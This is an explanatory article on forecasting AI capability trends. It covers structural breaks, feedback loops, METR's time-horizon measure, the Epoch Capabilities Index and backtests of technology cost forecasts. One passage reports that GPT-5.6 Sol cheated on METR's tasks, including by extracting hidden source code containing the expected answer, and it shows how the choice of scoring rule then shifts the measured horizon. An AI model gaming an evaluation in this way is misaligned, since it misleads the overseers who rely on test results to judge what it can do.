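# Forecasting AI progress when trends feed back, break and meet the unprecedented

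## Feedback, changing regimes and novelty: three ways a trend can mislead

AI forecasters estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date and how soon particular capabilities will arrive. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of cognitive work. Forecasters use expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and written scenarios. Most also rely at some point on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future.

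Forecasters have plenty of AI trends to extend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, reports that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. It also cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measured the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled human, and found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Trends this regular often hold for a while, but they mislead when the process behind them changes. AI progress could change that process in three ways: by altering its own speed, by shifting abruptly to a new pace, and by producing things without precedent.

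### What a trend forecast takes for granted

Anyone who extends a curve assumes that the process that produced the past data will also produce the future data. Brockwell and Davis point out in the textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* that a forecaster must assume something stays constant over time, and that in linear extrapolation this is the slope. AI forecasters usually take logarithms first, so that a quantity growing by a fixed percentage each year appears as a straight line. They then assume that the growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant, even if the quantity itself changes enormously.

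Statisticians call a process stationary when its mean and variance stay the same over time, and nonstationary when either changes. Hendry and Pretis's *All Change!* gives the example of mortality in London, where the average age at death was around 45 in the 1860s and is closer to 80 today. The spread has also changed, since some Victorians lived to twice the average age and nobody does now. AI test scores are also nonstationary. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, so the average over those years is a poor estimate of the scores at either end.

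A nonstationary series can still be easy to forecast if its growth rate is steady. When the logarithm of a quantity rises by the same amount each year, apart from noise, the yearly changes are stationary although the levels are not. Straight-line forecasts of AI depend on this weaker condition, which often fails elsewhere. Hendry and Pretis show that even the mean growth rate of British wages shifted several times between 1860 and 2014. Such shifts can also change the probabilities of events, so something that happened once a century under the old process may happen once a decade under the new one.

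### Breaks and regimes

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a trend, such as its slope, change. The periods between breaks are called regimes. British birth rates fell sharply after the contraceptive pill was introduced, and a demographer who had fitted a line to the preceding years would have found no sign of the fall in the data. METR's measurements of AI progress may also contain a break. Sarma and colleagues note that the most recent data suggest a faster pace than the seven-month doubling time of the full record. If the pace did change, a single line fitted to all the years mixes two regimes and understates the current pace.

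According to *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016), breaks harm forecasts more than most other modelling errors do. For example, a model of ice-cream sales that leaves out the weather will be less precise, but its forecasts will still be right on average as long as the weather varies as it always has. If summers turn permanently cooler, its forecasts will be consistently too high.

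Such misses can persist for a long time. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plot successive forecasts of American GDP around the Great Recession, each reaching eight quarters ahead. The forecasts repeatedly showed GDP returning to its old growth path while output fell, because many economic models have that return built in. They call such charts "hedgehog" graphs, since the failed forecasts stick out from the data like spines.

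### Feedback

Feedback here means an effect of AI progress on the pace of later AI progress. Positive feedback speeds up later progress, and negative feedback slows it down. Early steam engines created positive feedback by pumping water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and so made it worthwhile to build more and better engines. A fishing fleet creates negative feedback when it grows and depletes its fishing grounds, so that each additional boat earns less.

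Both kinds of feedback occur in AI. AI systems help researchers write code and design experiments, so better systems may speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Other feedback may slow progress. Language models learn from human writing, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that they will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

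Unlike a break, which happens at a particular date, feedback can be present from the start but too small to see. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure of capability would double every six months without help from AI. AI assistance makes progress 5% faster at first, and this boost doubles each time capability doubles. If the boost stays fixed within each doubling, each doubling takes six months divided by one plus the boost.

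| Capability (start = 1) | Month reached | Boost to the pace | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 5.7 | 10% | 5.5 months |
| 4 | 11.2 | 20% | 5.0 months |
| 8 | 16.2 | 40% | 4.3 months |
| 16 | 20.5 | 80% | 3.3 months |

After four doublings, the 5% boost grows to 80% (5% × 2⁴), but the early record gives little sign of it. Feedback shortens the first doubling by about nine days and the second by about seventeen. When capability reaches 4, a plain six-month doubling trend would have put it at 3.6, a gap of 10%. If a single measurement can be off by 20% in either direction, a handful of them will not be enough to distinguish the two curves.

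A forecaster who draws a straight line through those first two doublings gets a doubling time of 5.6 months and an excellent fit. In month 26 the process with feedback reaches 64, while the line gives about 25.

All of this depends on the boost continuing to double. Scarce data, scarce chips or harder research problems could hold it at 10%, and the first year would look much the same. A straight early record is therefore weak evidence for or against later feedback, and forecasters need separate evidence of how much AI speeds up research. That evidence is hard to get from researchers' own impressions. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 coding tools, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI assistance but believed it had made them 20% faster, an error much larger than a 5% effect.

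### Novelty of capability, method and circumstance

Novelty is the arrival of something that does not appear in past data. The new thing may be a capability, a method or a circumstance, and each causes a different problem for a forecast.

Powered flight was a novel capability, one that no earlier machine had. The ability of an AI system to carry out all of AI research without people would be another. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, writes in its textbook chapter *Forecasting* that before GPT-3 many experts expected complex reasoning to require specialised designs, but it emerged as developers made general language models larger. Some apparent jumps, however, come from the scoring method. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly under pass-or-fail marking improved smoothly once the researchers scored the probability that a model assigned to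 the right answer.

A new method achieves a result in a new way, as vaccination did in medicine and as chain of thought did in AI, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. New methods don't necessarily disrupt a trend, because a trend that spans many years already includes the effects of earlier inventions. Another invention of ordinary size may be what keeps the trend going, though an unusually large one could still change it.

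Novelty of circumstance is an unprecedented change in a technology's surroundings rather than in the technology itself. Economists' December 2019 forecasts of employment in 2020 failed because of a pandemic, and better employment data would not have helped. For AI, sweeping American export controls on advanced chips were such a change. These events can sometimes be foreseen. In *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Kokotajlo had anticipated both chip controls and chain of thought in a scenario he wrote in 2021. Their list of successes is self-reported and has no matching count of misses, but it does point to the value of reasoning about what governments and companies would want to do, which curve fitting cannot provide.

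Even if a trend continues exactly as predicted, we may not know what it means for the real world. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that long-steady trends often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which points on the line correspond to which real-world events. For example, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may fall smoothly, but no one can use that curve to predict how well a future model will play chess. The objection is strongest for abstract measures like this. Task length, measured in human working time, is easier to interpret, but a forecast that systems will complete week-long tasks still doesn't show what will happen once a laboratory runs thousands of these systems at once.

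### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to society into three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability, before broad social effects appear.
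- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

The stages can be decades apart. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but user numbers are weak evidence of how deeply firms have reorganised their work around a tool. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

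Survey answers also vary with the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues take to require economic deployment as well as capability, it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from wording, since framing the same definition differently can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

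Clearer definitions would not settle every disagreement. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

AI can speed up AI research as soon as a laboratory uses it internally, so this feedback could accelerate progress there while the public sees little deployment and economists see no transformation.

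### Points, distributions, conditions and scenarios

A point forecast names one value, such as a year, while a probability distribution spreads belief over many values. CeSIA reports that in 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Quoting only "2040" omits the 40% chance she gave to it arriving after 2050 or never.

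A conditional forecast is a prediction that depends on a stated assumption. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI systems could carry out week-long tasks by the late 2020s if the seven-month doubling time persisted, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. They recommend conditional forecasts to governments because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

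A scenario is a described course of events, with or without a probability. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, offers five, ranging from a new AI winter (a long lull in progress) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans against each. Readers easily mistake a vivid scenario for a central estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that *AI 2027* depicts roughly their mode, the most likely timing, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes one half.

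### What each method holds constant

Forecasting methods differ mainly in what they hold constant. CeSIA distinguishes zeroth-order forecasting, which uses the recent state of affairs or the average of similar past cases as the prediction, from first-order forecasting, which carries a rate of change forward. Forecasters who fit an S-shaped curve let the growth rate vary but fix the shape of the curve. Those who test for breaks hold the slope constant within each regime. In growth models with feedback, the pace can change from month to month, but the equations and their coefficients stay the same. Forecasts from human judgement rely on the forecasters' skill carrying over from past questions to new ones, and scenario writers rely on stable ideas about how people and institutions behave.

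This choice affects the stated uncertainty as well as the central estimate. Castle and Hendry forecast the logarithm of GDP from 1990 to 2030 with two models. One assumed a fixed linear trend, and the other let every shock shift the path permanently. The central forecasts were nearly the same, but the model with permanent shocks had a far wider margin of error, and the difference grew at longer range. Almost all the outcomes up to 2016 fell within the narrower margin, and Castle and Hendry consider the wider one an overestimate here. They still warn against imposing a fixed trend by habit, because when shocks do persist, it shrinks the reported uncertainty without reducing the real uncertainty.

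## How AI progress is measured, and how the measures change

Extending a trend requires measurements of the same quantity over many years. Ordinary AI benchmarks rarely provide them, because new models soon score close to 100% and researchers move on to a harder test with a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast test scores many years ahead, because tests hard enough to challenge future systems don't exist yet.

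Researchers have two main ways around this. METR converts test results into task lengths, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Both methods produce long data series, but both organisations revise their data and procedures as models improve, so a bend in the curve can come from a change in the pace of AI progress or in how it is measured.

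### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR first times people on the tasks it gives AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. METR uses expert estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

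Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The suite that METR (2026) describes has about 230 tasks, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

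Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first model's 80% horizon is then two hours, while the second's is only 30 minutes. The second model is much less dependable on short tasks, which the 50% horizon alone would not show.

METR then repeats the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and the spread of the results gives a wide confidence interval. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The same author warns against reading a horizon as the time an AI system can work alone. The horizon measures how much human work a task represents, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

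### One scale for many benchmarks

A capability index needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is again an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score 33% and GPT-5 should score 88%.

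A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values whose predictions come closest to the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them. Only differences between C and D affect the predictions, so adding the same number to every C and D would change nothing. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to one. Epoch rescales the results for its public index. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, on which METR found growth 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

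The method reduces each model to one number, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real abilities are more varied. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, their scores can't be used to tell how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Because the method estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, later results can also change the scores of old models.

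A point on the index has no obvious real-world meaning, so Ho and colleagues compared the models' capability scores with METR's horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. Forecasters now use similar fits to guess horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, so any error in METR's horizons carries over into the guesses.

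### New tasks, corrected code and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. It then retested 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, of six of these models.

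| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When the same models were tested on the new task suite, the old ones looked weaker than before and the recent ones stronger, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of these changes lie within the earlier confidence intervals. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

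The next change corrected a mistake in the analysis. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised large values of β, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much the result still depends on the fitted curve. METR put the model's corrected 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, which flattens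 the curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the horizon even more, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The suite was also running out of hard tasks. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could not reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60, although the two would have very different implications for the trend.

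A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- **Cheating counts as failure**, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **Cheating attempts are left out:** 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
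- **Cheating counts as success:** more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. The usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures, even though the model might have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. A forecaster adding Sol to the chart could make the trend appear to slow down or rise sharply by choosing a different scoring rule.

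METR published its next round of results in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of reporting by The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week. The new suite lets METR measure stronger models, but it also means the tasks have changed again partway through the series.

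### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, audits the public data on AI systems. Costa had set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. His record covers 62 AI systems and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. He selected the systems for his purpose, so his percentages describe this sample and not all AI models.

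Forecasters who want to know how much capability a given amount of training compute produces need a compute estimate and a METR horizon for the same system, but only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a compute estimate. Anyone who fits a line through the seven is relying on older closed models, because none of the sample's closed releases from 2026 had a compute estimate.

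Costa also tested whether horizons from METR's two versions can be combined in one chart. Using seven systems measured on both, he fitted a line relating the logarithm of the new horizon to the logarithm of the old one. The slope would be 1 if version 1.1 changed every horizon by the same percentage. He found 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (2^1.206), so joining old and new values without adjustment would distort the growth rate.

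Costa tested only seven systems, and he calculates that he would need about 31 to detect a slope of 1.1 reliably. But his estimate stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when he left out one system at a time, so no single system produced the result. The choice of scale can matter more than the sample. When he compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale and 1.31 on raw percentages.

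The audit also shows how much the record depends on METR. Of the 71 quantitative events Costa counted, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. That equals two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems METR measured. If he counted them that way, the share is somewhat inflated, because both horizons come from one fitted curve. Counting each system once would give 26 of 45 events, or 58%. Even then, an error in METR's tasks would affect more than half of the evidence, and few other organisations have long series to check METR's results against.

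### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Critics of METR's chart object to how it measures difficulty, as well as to its changes of version. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects measuring their difficulty by how long people take. METR itself calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first suite. If length determined difficulty, it should have passed each task of about that length roughly half the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third and always failed another third, so something other than length separated the easy tasks from the hard ones.

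The differences between kinds of work are larger still. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, as METR later summarised the results. A "two-hour horizon" therefore describes one collection of mostly technical tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, which suggests that the rate of growth carries over between fields better than the length of the horizon does.

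Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. Measured against those engineers, every horizon would be too long. If the error were the same percentage for all tasks, the doubling time would not change, but the trend could be wrong if the error grew or shrank with task length. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this possibility for the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

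Small numbers of tasks make short-term changes hard to interpret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where METR's data had only 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially. These are strong objections to comparing two neighbouring models or claiming a change of pace from a few points. They matter less for a trend over six years, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours and a twofold error makes little difference to the slope.

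### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

OpenAI began publishing results from its researchers' own work in September 2026. Its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, still needed human intervention more than half the time on jobs of four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's fuller November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

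In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these results to estimate 80% horizons. His estimate for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, which he had adjusted upward to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. He estimated about nine minutes for Google DeepMind from a similar chart released with its Gemini Argon model. He calculates that the models' ECI scores imply horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours).

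Those benchmark figures were converted from an index rather than measured directly. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure, though the model is another company's. The 80% threshold doesn't explain the gap either. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies that OpenAI's 50% horizon is near two hours, far below the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra.

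Part of the gap probably comes from how the human times were measured. METR's contractors see a project for the first time, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and may do the same job much faster. Naam cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold.

Real assignments are also less clearly defined than METR's tasks, which state what counts as success and have results a program can check. Developers train their models heavily on checkable tasks, so models may be better at them than at other work of equal length. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. Its November evaluation included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI models designed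 useful.

The two kinds of data also count success differently. OpenAI reports whether an agent finished on its own, so a job that needed one correction from a researcher can count against it even if the result was good. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks, but it will fall if they respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

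A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed that size and the doubling time were four months, real work would follow the same path as the benchmark about 20 months later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period for such a claim, and OpenAI changed its method between the two posts.

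Progress looks faster on longer tasks. OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than they had on tasks of two to four hours in March, so at those lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. If so, forecasts based on the 50% and 80% horizons would diverge.

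## Straight-line trends

A straight-line forecast fits a line to the logarithm of a measure. With base-2 logarithms, the model is

log₂(y) = a + bt + e

Here y is the measure, such as METR's time horizon, t is time in years, a sets the starting level, and e is the error, the gap between a measurement and the line. Adding one to log₂(y) doubles y, so b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time.

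Kwa and colleagues fitted this model to the release date and the logarithm of the horizon of each leading AI model. They used ordinary least squares, which finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope was about 1.76 doublings a year, or one every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single AI model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

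### From 12 hours to a working month

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues treat 167 hours as a month of full-time work, roughly the time a new employee needs to become useful. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. A forecaster multiplies 3.8 by the doubling time to estimate how long that will take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each from a different starting year.

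| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by more than a year, and the confidence intervals barely reflect this. METR's interval for the models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. For the full record, measured on the older task suite, it is 162 to 223 days, so the two don't overlap. Each interval describes the uncertainty about one slope, assuming that slope was constant throughout the window. A long window averages out more noise but may include years when progress had a different pace, while a short window is more current but has few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster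 trend.

The forecast also depends on the starting level. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the blogger foxphilip argues that policymakers should watch the slope, and that it makes no difference whether the latest horizon is really 12 or 16 hours. That gap is only 0.4 doublings, or five to twelve weeks, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in 22 months if the true value is 5 hours, and in 6 months if it is 66 hours.

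Over longer ranges, errors in the slope matter more than errors in the starting level. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, about eight doublings short of a month. Halving the starting level delayed the forecast by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years. The slope error adds to the delay at every doubling, whereas an error in the level shifts the forecast by the same number of doublings however distant the target is.

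### The slope and the forecast

A confidence interval for the slope covers the plausible values of b. A prediction interval covers the plausible values of a future measurement, and it is wider, because the new measurement will have an error of its own. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation s, the variance of a forecast for date t* is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

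where n is the number of measurements, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new measurement. The other two terms stand for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as t* moves away from the middle of the data.

The prediction interval widens further when errors accumulate, as in Castle and Hendry's GDP model with permanent shocks. If a new training method permanently raises what models can do, later models start from that higher level and the next shock adds to it. The interval then keeps widening even if the forecaster knows the slope exactly.

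Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours. The interval accounts for the limited number of tasks, attempts and models, and for some choices of method. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for whether benchmark results carry over to real work, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

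### A test on 53 technologies

Forecasters can estimate the missing uncertainty by checking how far off past forecasts were. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate on, but other technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

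Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value of y and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. A regression forecast starts from the fitted line instead, so it assumes that any gap between the latest value and the line will disappear. Farmer and Lafond found the random-walk forecast more accurate on average, especially at short range.

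Its errors come from two sources. The τ future shocks each have variance K², and together they contribute K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m noisy yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so it is multiplied by τ, and its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope contributes more than future shocks do. With five yearly changes in the record, the typical error grows from 1.1K at one year to 5.5K at ten. A further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K as well.

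Farmer and Lafond then backtested the model, using earlier data to forecast later data that was already known. For each technology and possible past date, they fitted the model to the preceding five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with range much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year following another, and a version of the model with shocks correlated across years matched the errors well. At the longest ranges, real progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

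Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, using 33 yearly price changes. The price had fallen by about 10% a year, and K was 0.15. From 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which puts the median forecast at 18% of the 2013 price. With correlated shocks, the standard error is about 1.03, so an unchanged price would be 1.65 standard errors above the forecast. Farmer and Lafond therefore gave a probability of roughly 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With independent shocks, the probability would be only about 1%.

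In the backtest, forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window to 16 years, as expected if the underlying process never changed. This favours using METR's full record, which gives a doubling time of 196 days. But Farmer and Lafond note that a shorter window can do better when the process changes, and the costs they studied may have been steadier than AI progress is.

Their sample probably makes trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. AI also improves much faster than anything in the sample. On the same logarithmic scale, METR's horizon grew by about 1.2 a year, against 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If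 that relationship extended to METR's horizon, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide it by about 2.6.

### Why a trend can last for decades

Between 1956 and 2013, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 to $0.82 in constant dollars. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, also held for decades. Such trends combine many separate improvements, so no single success or failure changes them much. Some technologies have no such trend. The price of coal, for example, fluctuated by a factor of about three after inflation over 150 years, with no clear long-term direction.

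Growing effort is another reason. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = c × Q^(−w)

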